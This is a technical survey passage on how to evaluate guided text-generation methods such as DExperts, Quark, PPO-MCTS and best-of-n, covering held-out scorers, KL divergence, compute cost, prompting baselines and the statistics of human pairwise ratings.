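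The simplest precaution is to steer with one scorer and grade with another. Researchers can train two classifiers on different labelled data and keep one for the final test. Ashok and Póczos (2024) tried to include more than one labelled data set per property for this purpose in ConGenBench, a collection they released in *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era*.

Comparing the two scores also gives a rough measure of the problem. If steering raises the success rate by 34 points on the guiding classifier but only 20 on the held-out one, the other 14 points may come from quirks of the guiding classifier. But the gap could also arise because the held-out classifier is worse at recognising success, so its accuracy on ordinary human-written text matters too.

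A second scorer helps less if it was trained on similar labels. For example, Welbl and colleagues trained a separate filter on Jigsaw's data, then checked it with Jigsaw's own scorer, Perspective.

A stronger reward model or an AI judge that is too slow to guide every text can still serve as the reference. Khalaf and colleagues use such a reference once, on a sample of outputs, to find the n at which the true reward peaks. Because the reference has then influenced the choice of n, the final test needs new prompts and, ideally, a third scorer.

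Human ratings are still necessary because a gold model only approximates human judgement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't capture any gap between the labels and what people want. A small rating budget is best spent on texts that pass the guiding scorer but fail the independent one, plus a random sample to estimate the overall rate.

### How far best-of-n moves the model

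Best-of-n is a natural baseline for guided decoding because it uses the same scorer but leaves the writing process alone. It also has a known limit on how far it can move a model's output from its usual text. The standard measure of this distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D = average of ln(q(x) / p(x)) over texts x from the steered system

Here q(x) is the probability that the steered system writes text x, and p(x) is the base model's probability. D is zero if the two systems are identical. It is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural.

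For best-of-n, imagine ranking everything the base model could write by score, with u running from 0 for the worst text to 1 for the best. One random sample is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale. The best of n samples has density n × uⁿ⁻¹, because any of the n samples can be the winner and the other n − 1 must fall below it. This density is also the ratio q/p, so the divergence is

D = ∫₀¹ n uⁿ⁻¹ ln(n uⁿ⁻¹) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n

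For n = 50, this gives 3.91 − 0.98 = 2.93 nats.

Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula is only an upper limit, although many papers treated it as exact. The derivation assumes that the model never writes the same text twice. If a model can write only two texts, each with probability ½, the most best-of-n can do is always choose the better one, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. The formula is accurate when every text is very unlikely, but it can be far too high for a model whose outputs have little variety left after training.

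Gao and colleagues found that the gold score under best-of-n follows a simple curve. With d as the square root of the divergence,

gain = d × (α − β × d)

where α sets the early benefit and β sets how fast the proxy's errors catch up. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β). They chose this formula from results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Here is the curve for invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25:

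| n | 4 | 10 | 50 | 147 | 1,000 | 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence from the formula, in nats | 0.64 | 1.40 | 2.93 | 4.00 | 5.91 | 10.00 |
| True gain | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.66 |

A single point on such a curve can mislead because the true gains at n = 10 and n = 60,000 are similar, even though the first setting leaves room for improvement and the second is much too high. Two methods are also hard to compare from one result each if one ran at a stronger setting. Running each method at several strengths and plotting reward against divergence from the base model is fairer, because it shows how much reward each method gains at the same divergence. Beirami and colleagues note that a small divergence also suggests that the model has kept most of its other abilities.

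With guided decoding, the divergence adds up token by token. In the soup example from the start, DExperts at α = 1 adds 0.35 nats at the word it steers. At α = 3.2 it adds 1.65 nats, more than half of what best-of-50 can add over a whole text. Most other tokens add much less, because the expert and anti-expert usually agree.

Gao and colleagues warn against using the divergence in these plots to compare the amount of optimisation across methods. They found that reinforcement learning produced far more divergence than best-of-n for the same gain. A change unrelated to the goal, such as using more semicolons, increases the divergence without affecting the reward. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score. An evaluation of guided decoding can show both plots, with an independent scorer in place of the gold model.

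### What the PPO-MCTS ablations support

Liu and colleagues published single points for PPO-MCTS, without divergences, but tested an unusually wide range of alternatives. The table shows the results for steering negative prompts towards positive text. The perplexities are again calculated on the assumption that the published figures are natural logarithms.

| Method | Success rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
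| GPT-2 Large, no PPO | 22.6% | 33 |
| GPT-2 Large, best-of-n chosen by the reward model | 37.3% | 33 |
| PPO | 52.4% | 36 |
| PPO, best-of-n chosen by the value model | 51.5% | 35 |
| PPO, best-of-n chosen by the reward model | 72.2% | 36 |
| PPO, value model without tree search | 62.5% | 140 |
| PPO, tree search with the reward model | 81.0% | 45 |
| PPO, "4x more steps" | 75.5% | 48 |
| PPO, "9x more steps" | 86.3% | 62 |
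| PPO-MCTS | 86.7% | 31 |
| PPO "4x more steps", then PPO-MCTS | 96.2% | 41 |

In the main comparison, PPO-MCTS scored 35 points higher than best-of-n (n = 50) with the value model choosing the text. But this version of best-of-n did slightly worse than taking one random sample, so the value model did not help in choosing among complete texts. Liu and colleagues explain elsewhere in the paper that PPO does not train the value model to match the reward at the end of a text. The value model's strength is predicting how an unfinished text will turn out, which best-of-n does not use.

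When the reward model was used to select the output instead, best-of-n reached 72.2% and PPO-MCTS's lead shrank to less than 15 points. The choice of selector therefore accounted for more than half of the apparent advantage. This second comparison favours best-of-n in one way, because its selector is also the classifier that grades the results, while PPO-MCTS ran without access to it. PPO-MCTS still scored higher, which is good evidence that looking ahead during writing helps more than choosing afterwards, at least by this classifier's standard.

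However, 72.2% is surprisingly low. If the selector and the grader score the same text, best-of-50 fails only when all 50 candidates fail, so even a prompt with a 5% success rate per candidate would succeed 92% of the time. The PPO model would therefore have produced almost nothing that passed on about a quarter of the prompts. GPT-2 without PPO would have produced almost nothing that passed on about 60% of the prompts, while roughly 60% of its single samples passed on the rest. That split would be strange, because GPT-2 had originally failed all 25 times on each of these prompts.

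Perhaps the selector scored the prompt and continuation together while the grader scored only the continuation, or the other way round. This small difference would make best-of-n choose by the wrong standard and understate its true success rate. The paper doesn't rule this out, so the 15-point lead may still be too large.

The toxicity test includes only the weaker best-of-n baseline, in which the value model selects the output. The sentiment results suggest that selecting with the reward model would have done better.

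The right way to test whether the value model matters is to compare PPO-MCTS with a tree search guided by the reward model. PPO-MCTS scores 5.7 points higher and has lower perplexity. Theory predicts a lead, because the reward model learned from complete texts and the search has to score partial ones. But the published rates suggest that the test used only about 128 prompts, which gives a standard error of up to 3.5 points on a rate of 81%, so the size of the lead is uncertain.

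The evidence for the tree search is strongest on fluency. Without the search, the success rate fell by 24 points and perplexity rose more than fourfold. Part of the 24-point drop comes from different settings, because the simpler method considered 10 candidate tokens at each step and PPO-MCTS considered 50. With 10 candidates and 10 simulations, PPO-MCTS had a success rate of 79.0% at its usual temperatures and between 62.6% and 84.2% at others. At the low end of that range, the search improves perplexity but not the success rate.

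In another ablation, Liu and colleagues started each new branch's value at zero instead of at the parent's value. Success fell to 78.8%, and dist-2 fell from 0.79 to 0.36. Raising the exploration constant from 8 to 32 brought dist-2 back to 0.77 but lowered success to 74.0%.

PPO alone almost matched PPO-MCTS when trained for "9x more" steps, which presumably means 1,000, since "4x more" means 500 instead of 100. Its success rate was 86.3%, 0.4 points lower than PPO-MCTS, but its perplexity was twice as high. The claim that search beats longer training therefore depends on fluency, not on the success rate. Adding search to the 500-step model raised its success rate from 75.5% to 96.2%. However, over-optimisation is most likely in this combined setting, because the longer training and the search both optimise for the same classifier's score.

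### Matching the computation

With 50 simulations per token, PPO-MCTS needs about 100 times as many model calls as ordinary sampling, because each simulation runs both the policy and the value model. Whether best-of-50 is an equally expensive rival depends on what the evaluator counts. The table estimates the cost of one 20-token continuation, assuming equal-sized models that store their earlier computations, and leaving out the prompt:

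| Method | Model calls | Tokens processed | Steps that must run in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Best-of-50 chosen by the value model | 1,050 | 2,000 | 21 |
| PPO-MCTS, 5 simulations per token | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| PPO-MCTS, 50 simulations per token | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |

Best-of-50 and PPO-MCTS with 50 simulations process the same number of tokens, but best-of-50 makes about half as many model calls. This is because each generation call processes one new token, while the value model reads all 20 tokens of a finished text in a single call. Matching the number of calls would allow 95 samples. The gap in waiting time can be much larger, because a computer with enough memory can generate all 50 samples in parallel, while each simulation of the search depends on the one before. Reusing parts of the search tree narrows the gap by an amount that varies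 with the text.

Each measure of compute is incomplete. Counting model calls gives a small classifier the same weight as a large language model, so multiplying the tokens each model processes by its size gives a better estimate of the arithmetic. Counting only generated tokens leaves out the scorer. Users notice running time, but it depends on the hardware and on how well the researchers wrote the code. A good report gives both the arithmetic and the measured time, along with the hardware and batch size.

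Showing results at several compute budgets is even better, and PPO-MCTS looks stronger at a small budget than its headline comparison suggests. With only 5 simulations per token, it scored 73.1%, slightly more than best-of-50 chosen by the reward model, with about a fifth of the model calls. It may be the better choice for someone who needs one positive continuation, but its outputs were less varied (a dist-2 of 0.63 against 0.82), so best-of-n may be better for someone who wants several different ones.

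Kanai and colleagues compared their method, AISP, with best-of-n using the same number of samples. But AISP's rounds must run one after another, while best-of-n can generate all its samples in parallel. They therefore also tested a version of AISP that processes several prompts at once with fewer samples for each, and it outperformed best-of-n with the same number of rounds. According to Beirami and colleagues, a variant of best-of-n that chooses the best of n short blocks as the text grows usually gives a similar balance of reward and divergence with a tenth as many samples.

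Training compute is harder to put on the same scale, because training happens once while search runs for every text. PPO-MCTS with 50 simulations adds 1,980 model calls to each continuation. If extra PPO training took as much compute as 20 million calls, search would use more compute in total after about 10,000 continuations. A small experiment may never generate that many, but a popular chatbot would do so within minutes.

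### The simplest rival: asking

Prompting was a weak alternative to early guided decoding, because GPT-2 was not trained to follow instructions. Today a user can tell an instruction-tuned model to "continue this text and make it positive". This adds a few tokens to the prompt and needs no classifier, value model or search.

Ashok and Póczos compared both approaches on Mistral, Falcon and MPT, three open models with 7 billion parameters. They tested base and instruction-tuned models, using prompts from the original toxicity and sentiment tests. For each task, they took 50 prompts and generated one output per method for each prompt. Three crowdworkers rated each output from 1 to 10 for the desired property and for fluency. One of the researchers also wrote continuations as a human baseline.

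Their guided methods included DExperts and two others. FUDGE uses a classifier that predicts from an unfinished text whether the finished one will have the desired property. NeuroLogic A\*esque completes the text greedily after each candidate token and scores the result. These are the average ratings for Mistral:

| Method | Model version | Non-toxic | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human writer | | 7.92 | 8.04 |
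| Instruction only | Instruction-tuned | 7.86 | 8.11 |
| Instruction and two examples | Instruction-tuned | 7.72 | 7.69 |
| NeuroLogic | Instruction-tuned | 7.48 | 7.53 |
| FUDGE | Instruction-tuned | 7.35 | 7.49 |
| DExperts | Base | 7.22 | 7.39 |
| No steering | Base | 6.48 | 7.26 |

The plain instruction beat every guided method on both tasks and came close to the human writer, although the researchers had not tried to improve its wording. The best prompt also did best with Falcon and MPT. Fluency ratings were similar for most methods.

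The sentiment result is less informative about difficult prompts. Ashok and Póczos mixed the neutral, positive and negative prompts, and the unsteered model already scored 7.26, so there was little room to improve. They did not report separate results for the negative prompts, where guided decoding had its clearest gains over GPT-2.

Guided decoding did better than instructing the model on some rules that a computer can check exactly, but worse on others. When the task was to write exactly two sentences, guided decoding with NeuroLogic succeeded every time, and instructing the model succeeded 92% of the time. For exactly three sentences, the rates were 96% and 88%. Instructing the model worked far better for writing one sentence (88% against 50%) and for staying within five words (72% against 5%). Neither method ever produced a text with exactly two verbs.

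Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison in *AxBench*, but with methods that change a model's internal activations instead of scoring candidate tokens. They tried to make two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, work each of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into replies to ordinary instructions. For the prompting baseline, another language model wrote a prompt for each concept.

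An AI judge gave each reply three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for expressing the concept, following the original instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, 3 ÷ (1/a + 1/b + 1/c), so a single low rating reduces it sharply. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while 2, 2 and 0 give zero. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, chose the best on five instructions and tested it on five others, so a strength that did well by chance on the first five would not inflate the reported score.

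Prompting averaged 0.894, compared with 0.543 for the best method that steered internal activations and 0.165 for sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks a model's activations into many separate features, which researchers can strengthen. Prompting's score also rose the most with model size, from about 0.71 with the smaller Gemma to 1.07 with the larger one. This suggests that prompting would do even better with current models, though language models wrote the benchmark's prompts and judged the results, which may have favored prompting.

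Better feature selection has since narrowed the gap. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used labelled examples to choose and label the autoencoder features, and came close to the benchmark's result for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs relatively little compute. LoRA averaged 0.615 in the original comparison, so sparse autoencoders would still score well below prompting even if they matched it.

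Guided decoding keeps an advantage where an instruction is a poor way to express or enforce the goal. A reward model can learn goals that exist only as examples or ratings, such as one company's record of which replies its customers liked. A steering strength also gives finer control than phrases like "slightly more positive", especially when a prompt has to set two qualities at once. Labroo and colleagues found that setting two qualities in a prompt greatly weakened one of the models they tested. Users can also write prompts that make a model ignore its instructions. These prompts don't work in the same way on a separate scorer, although users may still find text that it scores wrongly.

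Prompting and guided decoding can also be combined easily. For a model that follows instructions, the useful test is to give every system the same well-written instruction and then compare ordinary sampling, best-of-n and guided decoding with equal compute. Any gain from guided decoding is then an improvement over what the user could get from the instruction alone.

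## Human pairwise comparison: questions, samples and uncertainty

A second automatic scorer can share the first one's mistakes, so the founding papers on guided decoding also asked people to compare outputs. These human comparisons cover hundreds of texts instead of hundreds of thousands, so chance affects their results much more.

### The three questions

The DExperts, Quark and PPO-MCTS experiments used almost the same protocol. A crowdworker sees a prompt and two continuations from different methods. For each of three questions, the worker picks one continuation or declares a tie. Three workers judge each pair.

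The first question is which continuation better meets the goal. For toxicity, Lu and colleagues asked "which one is less rude, disrespectful or unreasonable?" For sentiment, they asked which was more positive or more negative. The second question, on fluency, is which continuation is "more grammatically correct and coherent".

The third question, on topicality, combines several qualities. In the DExperts version, the better continuation is natural and relevant and follows logically from the prompt. Lu and colleagues added consistency of tone, word choice and structure, and the PPO-MCTS study reused their wording. A worker who finds one continuation more relevant and the other closer in style has to weigh relevance against style, and the answer doesn't show how.

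This wording can also penalise success in the sentiment test. For the prompt "The harvest failed, and", the continuation "the village went hungry" keeps the tone, while "neighbours sent more grain than anyone could eat" is just as relevant but changes the tone, as the task requires. The questions also overlap, because a continuation that doesn't follow from the prompt may seem both less coherent and less topical.

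### What people preferred

For the toxicity test of DExperts, Liu and colleagues chose 120 non-toxic prompts and compared DExperts with GPT-2, PPLM, DAPT and GeDi. They sampled two pairs of continuations per prompt for each baseline, giving 240 comparisons per baseline and 960 in total. Workers rated DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 more often than the reverse, by 10 percentage points, and rated the two equally fluent. DExperts also did better than the other three baselines on toxicity.

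The sentiment comparisons were smaller, with 30 prompts and 60 pairs for each rival and steering direction. When positive prompts were steered negative, workers preferred DExperts on sentiment 62% to 78% of the time against every rival except GeDi. GeDi came close on sentiment but was much less fluent and topical. When negative prompts were steered positive, DExperts beat every rival, including unsteered GPT-2, on all three questions. Workers found DExperts more fluent than GPT-2 even though its text had higher perplexity.

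Lu and colleagues compared Quark with six baselines on each task. The table shows some of their toxicity results. Each cell gives the percentage of judgements that favoured Quark, then the percentage that favoured the baseline. The rest were ties.

| Rival | Less toxic, web prompts | More topical, web prompts | More fluent, web prompts | Less toxic, story prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 21, 7 | 22, 14 | 26, 19 | 18, 6 |
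| DExperts | 14, 10 | 18, 18 | 26, 21 | 16, 7 |
| DAPT | 12, 12 | 20, 16 | 23, 18 | 16, 10 |
| PPO | 12, 12 | 22, 14 | 28, 18 | 15, 8 |

The Quark paper states that people rated Quark less toxic, more topical and more fluent than every baseline on both kinds of prompts, but its table shows that on web prompts Quark tied with PPO and DAPT on toxicity and with DExperts on topicality. On sentiment, Quark led PPO by 16% to 6% when the target was positive and by 37% to 21% when it was negative.

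Quark can tie with PPO on toxicity in the human comparison and still have a better automatic score, because the automatic score depends on each prompt's worst continuation, while workers see continuations drawn at random. At most 4.4% of PPO's continuations were toxic by the classifier's standard, so most pairs contained no toxic continuation. When workers saw a difference, they were mostly comparing degrees of mild rudeness or guessing.

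### How certain is an eight-point lead?

For the toxicity test of PPO-MCTS, Liu and colleagues used 100 prompts with two pairs each, for a total of 200 comparisons and 600 individual ratings. Workers preferred PPO-MCTS in 27% of judgements and PPO in 19%, and rated the other 54% as ties. The paper reports a margin of 30%, which is probably the 8-point gap divided by 27. Dividing by 19 would have given 42%. The 8-point gap is easier to interpret and does not depend on the choice of denominator.

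To find the uncertainty, score each judgement as +1 for PPO-MCTS, −1 for PPO and 0 for a tie. If w is the share of wins and l the share of losses, the average score is w − l, and

variance = w + l − (w − l)² = 0.27 + 0.19 − 0.08² = 0.454

95% interval = (w − l) ± 1.96 × √(variance ÷ n)

Here n is the number of independent observations, and the conclusion depends on what counts as one:

| What counts as independent | n | Margin, in points | 95% interval for the gap |
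|---|---|---|---|
| Every rating | 600 | ±5.4 | 2.6 to 13.4 |
| Every comparison | 200 | ±9.3 | −1.3 to 17.3 |
| Every prompt | 100 | ±13.2 | −5.2 to 21.2 |

The first row is too optimistic. If one continuation contains an insult, all three workers will probably react to it, so their votes are largely one piece of evidence. Two comparisons that share a prompt can also be related, because a prompt about a bar fight, for example, may bring out the same weakness in a method in both. The last row assumes the extreme case in which all six ratings of a prompt are always identical.

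The true margin lies between these extremes. Let r be the correlation between two ratings of the same pair, and s the correlation between ratings of different pairs from the same prompt. Each rating shares its pair with two others and its prompt with three more, so the margin from the first row grows by a factor of √(1 + 2r + 3s). With r = 0.4 and s = 0.1, the margin is 7.8 points and the interval just excludes zero. Raising s to 0.2 widens the margin to 8.4 points, and the interval then includes zero. The paper does not report r or s, or whether the percentages count single ratings or majority votes. The result favours PPO-MCTS, but chance could plausibly explain it.

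The simplest sound analysis averages all the ratings of a prompt and computes the interval from the 100 averages. If the six scores for a prompt are +1, +1, 0, 0, 0 and −1, its average is 0.17. This accounts for any correlation within a prompt, but not for a worker who rates many prompts and has unusual taste. A mixed-effects model can handle both. In its basic form,

score = average gap + prompt effect + pair effect + worker effect + remaining noise

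The model estimates how much each effect varies and widens the interval to match. Scoring a loss, tie and win as −1, 0 and +1 also treats the two steps as equal, which workers may not intend. *Human evaluations in NLP are even more under-powered than you think* (Howcroft and Rieser, 2021) shows by simulation that mixed-effects models for ordered categories detect small differences better, especially when ratings vary a lot.

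The same calculation applies to results that look like ties. Workers preferred PPO-MCTS and PPO equally often on fluency, at 43% each. If the 200 comparisons are independent, the margin is ±13 points, so one method could still be noticeably more fluent. On topicality, PPO-MCTS led by 45% to 37%. This 8-point gap is the same as for toxicity, but its margin of ±12.5 points is wider because fewer judgements were ties.

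Quark's lead over PPO on story prompts, 15% to 8%, is borderline too. With 200 independent comparisons, the margin of error would be 6.6 points, just under the 7-point gap. But the stated total of 1,200 comparisons equals 100 prompts × 6 rivals × 2 pairs, so the 100 prompts may include both web and story prompts. If each kind had 100 comparisons per rival, the margin of error would be 9.3 points.

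### When raters disagree

Krippendorff's alpha, which Welbl and colleagues used for their toxicity ratings, corrects raw agreement for chance:

α = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance

Suppose two workers judge ten pairs, and their only answers are "left is less toxic" and "tie":

| | Both say "left" | Both say "tie" | They differ | Raw agreement | Disagreement expected by chance | Alpha |
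|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 80% | 53% | 0.62 |
| Case 2 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 80% | 19% | −0.06 |

In case 1, half of the 20 answers are "left" and half are "tie". Two answers drawn at random would differ 2 × (10/20) × (10/19) = 53% of the time. The observed disagreement is 20%, so alpha is 1 − 0.20/0.53 = 0.62. In case 2, 18 of the 20 answers are "tie", so random answers would rarely differ and the same raw agreement is no better than chance. The toxicity comparison between Quark and PPO on web prompts is closer to case 2, because 76% of its judgements are ties. A report should therefore give both alpha and raw agreement.

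Neither the Quark paper nor the PPO-MCTS paper reports an alpha for its toxicity comparisons. The Quark paper reports alphas of 0.35 to 0.45 only for a separate study, in which workers rated repetitive text on a five-point scale.

Low agreement may mean that raters were careless, but it can also reflect real differences in what people find offensive. Liu and colleagues mention reclaimed slurs in the DExperts paper. A word that members of a group use with affection can be hostile in other contexts, so two attentive raters may judge the same sentence differently. Adding raters would measure that disagreement more precisely but wouldn't remove it. A majority vote hides the minority's view, and its result depends on who took part.

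Asking raters to reconsider their ratings can help separate carelessness from real disagreement. Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, brought two English teachers together to discuss the story ratings on which they differed most. In about 20% of cases, a teacher disagreed with their own earlier rating because of a lapse. After discussion, they agreed on 80% of the stories that were still in dispute. The remaining disagreements reflected how strict each teacher was. Some disputes were about how to interpret the question, such as whether slang that suits a story counts as bad grammar.

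### Can crowdworkers judge generated text?

Karpinska and colleagues also tested crowdworkers on text whose relative quality was fairly clear. They took 200 prompts from a Reddit writing forum, each with a story by a person and a story by a GPT-2 model trained on such stories. Three raters scored each story from 1 to 5 on grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and likability. These are the average scores for relevance:

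| Raters and set-up | Human stories | GPT-2 stories |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers, who saw one kind of story only | 3.46 to 3.71, depending on the day | 3.44 |
| Crowdworkers, who saw both side by side | 3.49 | 2.70 |
| English teachers, who rated the two kinds a week apart | 3.82 | 2.54 |

When crowdworkers saw only one kind of story, GPT-2 stories scored about as well as human stories did on their lowest-scoring day. The difference became clear when workers saw both together. This supports pairwise comparison, because workers can judge each text against the other. But if both continuations come from models, the pair gives workers no human writing to use as a standard. *Locally Typical Sampling*, a 2022 paper on another decoding method, mixed human-written texts with the model outputs in random order.

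Many workers rushed. The platform recorded an average of 360 seconds per story for one worker, but the gaps between that worker's submissions averaged 22 seconds. The same worker's median was 13 seconds, and the fastest teacher took roughly four times as long. Workers with a median time under 40 seconds supplied about 42% of all ratings. Repeating the same task on three weekdays with new workers gave alphas for agreement on grammar of 0.21, −0.03 and 0.18, even though all the workers had passed the usual filters for experience, approval rate and location.

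Short continuations take less effort to read than 150-word stories, so these problems may be milder in tests of guided decoding. However, the survey *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) cites evidence that crowdworkers judge generated text more by its form than by its content. They may therefore not notice when a fluent continuation contradicts its prompt, which the topicality question is meant to reveal.

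Workers can now also hand the task to a chatbot. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used a language model for a summarising task. Chatbot use is harder to detect in pairwise comparisons, because picking one of two options leaves no written text to inspect. Attention checks offer little protection, since the AI survey-taker Westwood built in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025) passed 99.8% of standard ones. If workers consult chatbots, the "human" results partly reflect an AI's judgments, so their agreement with an AI judge is no longer independent evidence that either is right.

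### Small samples and failed repeats

Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect a real effect of a given size. In an example from Card and colleagues, 65% of people truly prefer one dialogue system to another. A study with 100 people would find a significant difference more than 80% of the time, but one with 25 people would do so only about 30% of the time.

Card and colleagues also simulated studies that use rating scales, based on the variation in several large data sets. The most common design at a major 2019 conference was three workers and 100 items. With typical variation, that design could reliably detect only gaps of at least a fifth of the scale, or 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5. In *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT*, Wei, Kocmi and Federmann (2022) found the same problem in machine translation, where typical budgets for pairwise comparisons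 are often too small for a reliable result.

For a pairwise test with ties, the number of independent comparisons needed for 80% power is about

n = 7.84 × (d − g²) ÷ g²

where g is the true gap and d is the share of judgements that are not ties. If half are ties, the numbers are:

| True gap, in points | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons needed | 1,560 | 384 | 166 | 90 |

Small studies also overestimate the effects they find. With 200 independent comparisons, half of them ties, a gap must reach nearly 10 points to be significant. If the true gap is 5 points, every significant result in the right direction will be at least about twice the true size. Journals and conferences that favour significant results would then publish mostly overestimates.

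Many papers don't give readers enough information to judge how reliable their results are. Garces Arias and colleagues found that the share of text-generation papers that used any statistical inference fell from 32.6% in 2022 to 28.0% in 2024. Of the 45 papers that Karpinska and colleagues surveyed, 14 did not report how many people rated each item, and 32 did not report the workers' qualifications.

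Missing details also make it hard to repeat a study. ReproHum, a project in which many laboratories set out to repeat published human evaluations of language systems, met this problem at the start. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, report that only 13% of the papers they examined were practical to reproduce and had enough obtainable information. They then found flaws in all but one of the experiments they had selected. The project changed its plan and decided to standardise each experiment before having it repeated twice.

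### A minimum design

A reasonable minimum for comparing two methods is 400 prompts, with one pair of continuations per prompt and three raters per pair. If half the judgements are ties, this design has an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 8 to 10 points, depending on how strongly the three ratings correlate. It needs twice as many ratings as the PPO-MCTS toxicity study, 1,200 in total, but having four times as many prompts helps more. At the prices Karpinska and colleagues paid per story, 1,200 ratings would cost about $290 from crowdworkers or $375 from teachers. The small difference in cost is a good reason to hire people with relevant experience, whose identity and working time the researchers can check.

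Raters should not know which method wrote which text, and software should randomise the left-right order separately for each pair. Each rater should first practise on 10 to 20 pairs, the number of stories the teachers said they needed to settle on a standard. A limit of 40 pairs per person would require at least 30 raters and keep a few fast workers from dominating the result. Some extra pairs should include a human-written continuation to check that raters can recognise good text. For toxicity, a second sample should compare the continuation with the highest toxicity score from each method, because random pairs rarely include the worst cases.

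The topicality question should be split into two, one about whether the continuation is relevant and one about whether it follows logically. If tone matters, it should have a separate question, except in the sentiment test, which should not include one.

Researchers should allow ties and decide how to count them before collecting data. The main result should be wins minus losses as a share of all judgements, reported alongside the percentages of wins, ties and losses. Dropping the ties would change the PPO-MCTS toxicity result from 27% against 19% to 59% against 41%, making the same evidence look far more decisive.

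A report of a human pairwise comparison should give the exact questions, the numbers of prompts, pairs and raters, the pay, the dates, and the rules for excluding raters, with the number excluded. It should also give an uncertainty interval that treats prompts as the independent units, and rater agreement for each question. Publishing the individual ratings with anonymous rater labels would let others fit a mixed-effects model or check whether different groups of raters disagreed.

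## Combining automatic and human results into a verdict

An evaluation of guided decoding can produce a success rate, a perplexity, a diversity score and three human comparisons. The verdict is easy if these results all favour the same method, but in the sentiment test of PPO-MCTS they don't.

### When the measures disagree

By the automatic measures, PPO-MCTS looks clearly better than ordinary sampling from the same PPO policy. The success rate rose by 34 points for positive steering and 26 for negative steering, perplexity improved slightly in both directions, and dist-2 fell by only 0.03. Liu and colleagues summarise this as a large gain in success that maintains fluency, diversity and topicality. But none of the automatic measures tests topicality, so that part of the claim has to rest on the human comparisons. These used 100 prompts per direction, with two pairs of continuations per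 prompt and three raters per pair:

| Steering | Question | Preferred PPO-MCTS | Preferred PPO | Gap, in points | Margin if pairs are independent | Margin if only prompts are |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Sentiment | 49% | 27% | +22 | ±11.7 | ±16.5 |
| Positive | Fluency | 50% | 37% | +13 | ±12.8 | ±18.1 |
| Positive | Topicality | 37% | 44% | −7 | ±12.4 | ±17.6 |
| Negative | Sentiment | 47% | 29% | +18 | ±11.8 | ±16.7 |
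| Negative | Fluency | 34% | 44% | −10 | ±12.2 | ±17.2 |
| Negative | Topicality | 30% | 50% | −20 | ±12.1 | ±17.1 |

The 95% margins are calculated as in the toxicity comparison. Three gaps exceed even the wider margin: the preference for PPO-MCTS on sentiment under both positive and negative steering, and its loss of topicality under negative steering. The fluency gain under positive steering barely exceeds the narrower margin, and the other two gaps could easily be due to chance.

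Testing six gaps also raises the chance of at least one false positive. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% error rate by the number of tests, widens every margin by about a third. The same three gaps still exceed their margins if the pairs are independent, but all three fall just short if only the prompts are independent.

The summary is therefore right about sentiment, but its claim about topicality is doubtful. Averaged over both directions, PPO-MCTS lost 13.5 points on topicality, more than the stricter margin of 12.3. The average fluency gap is close to zero, but it combines a gain in one direction with a possible loss in the other. Under negative steering, the data are compatible with anything from a 22-point loss of fluency to a 2-point gain, so they don't show that fluency was maintained. Perplexity improved there while raters tended to find the text less fluent, but the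 data don't prove that perplexity was misleading.

PPO-MCTS may have scored lower on topicality partly because the question's wording favors a consistent tone. It reversed the tone of positive prompts more often than PPO did, with a success rate of 91% against 65%. Comparing only the pairs in which both continuations reached the target sentiment would help to show whether the wording or the search lowered the score. If raters still found PPO-MCTS less topical, the search would probably be making the text drift off the subject.

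### Four decision rules

Researchers can turn several measures into one verdict in different ways, and the choice can decide the winner. Here are invented results for an unsteered model and three guided methods:

| Method | Positive | Fluent | On topic | All three at once | Average of the first three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 40% | 95% | 90% | 35% | 75.0% |
| A | 65% | 90% | 88% | 58% | 81.0% |
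| B | 99% | 75% | 74% | 52% | 82.7% |
| C | 80% | 94% | 60% | 45% | 78.0% |

**Improving the goal within a margin** means choosing the method with the highest success rate among those whose fluency stays within a stated distance of the base model. With a margin of 3 points, the choice is C, because A and B lose 5 and 20 points of fluency. But 40% of C's text is off topic, which doesn't affect the choice because the rule has no margin for topicality.

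The margin is also a judgement, so researchers should fix it before they see the results. The whole confidence interval should lie within the margin, since a small sample can otherwise hide a large loss. Suppose the human comparisons of PPO-MCTS had allowed a loss of at most 10 points. If the pairs are treated as independent, PPO-MCTS would pass on fluency under positive steering but not under negative steering, and it would not pass on topicality under either.

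**Another rule is to count only outputs that meet every criterion.** Under this rule, A wins with 58%. *Output Composability of QLoRA PEFT Modules for Plug-and-Play Attribute-Controlled Text Generation* (2026) applies it to sentiment and topic together, and decides each label by a majority vote of several classifiers. The result is easy to interpret as the share of usable text.

Measuring the share of outputs that meet all three criteria requires judging the same outputs on each criterion, because separate averages don't show how often the criteria are met together. From B's three percentages alone, that share could be anywhere from 48% to 74%. Classifier errors also build up. If three independent checks each recognise 90% of the texts that meet their criterion, only 73% of the texts that meet all three will pass. The measure also treats a text that narrowly misses one criterion as a failure,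 the same as gibberish.

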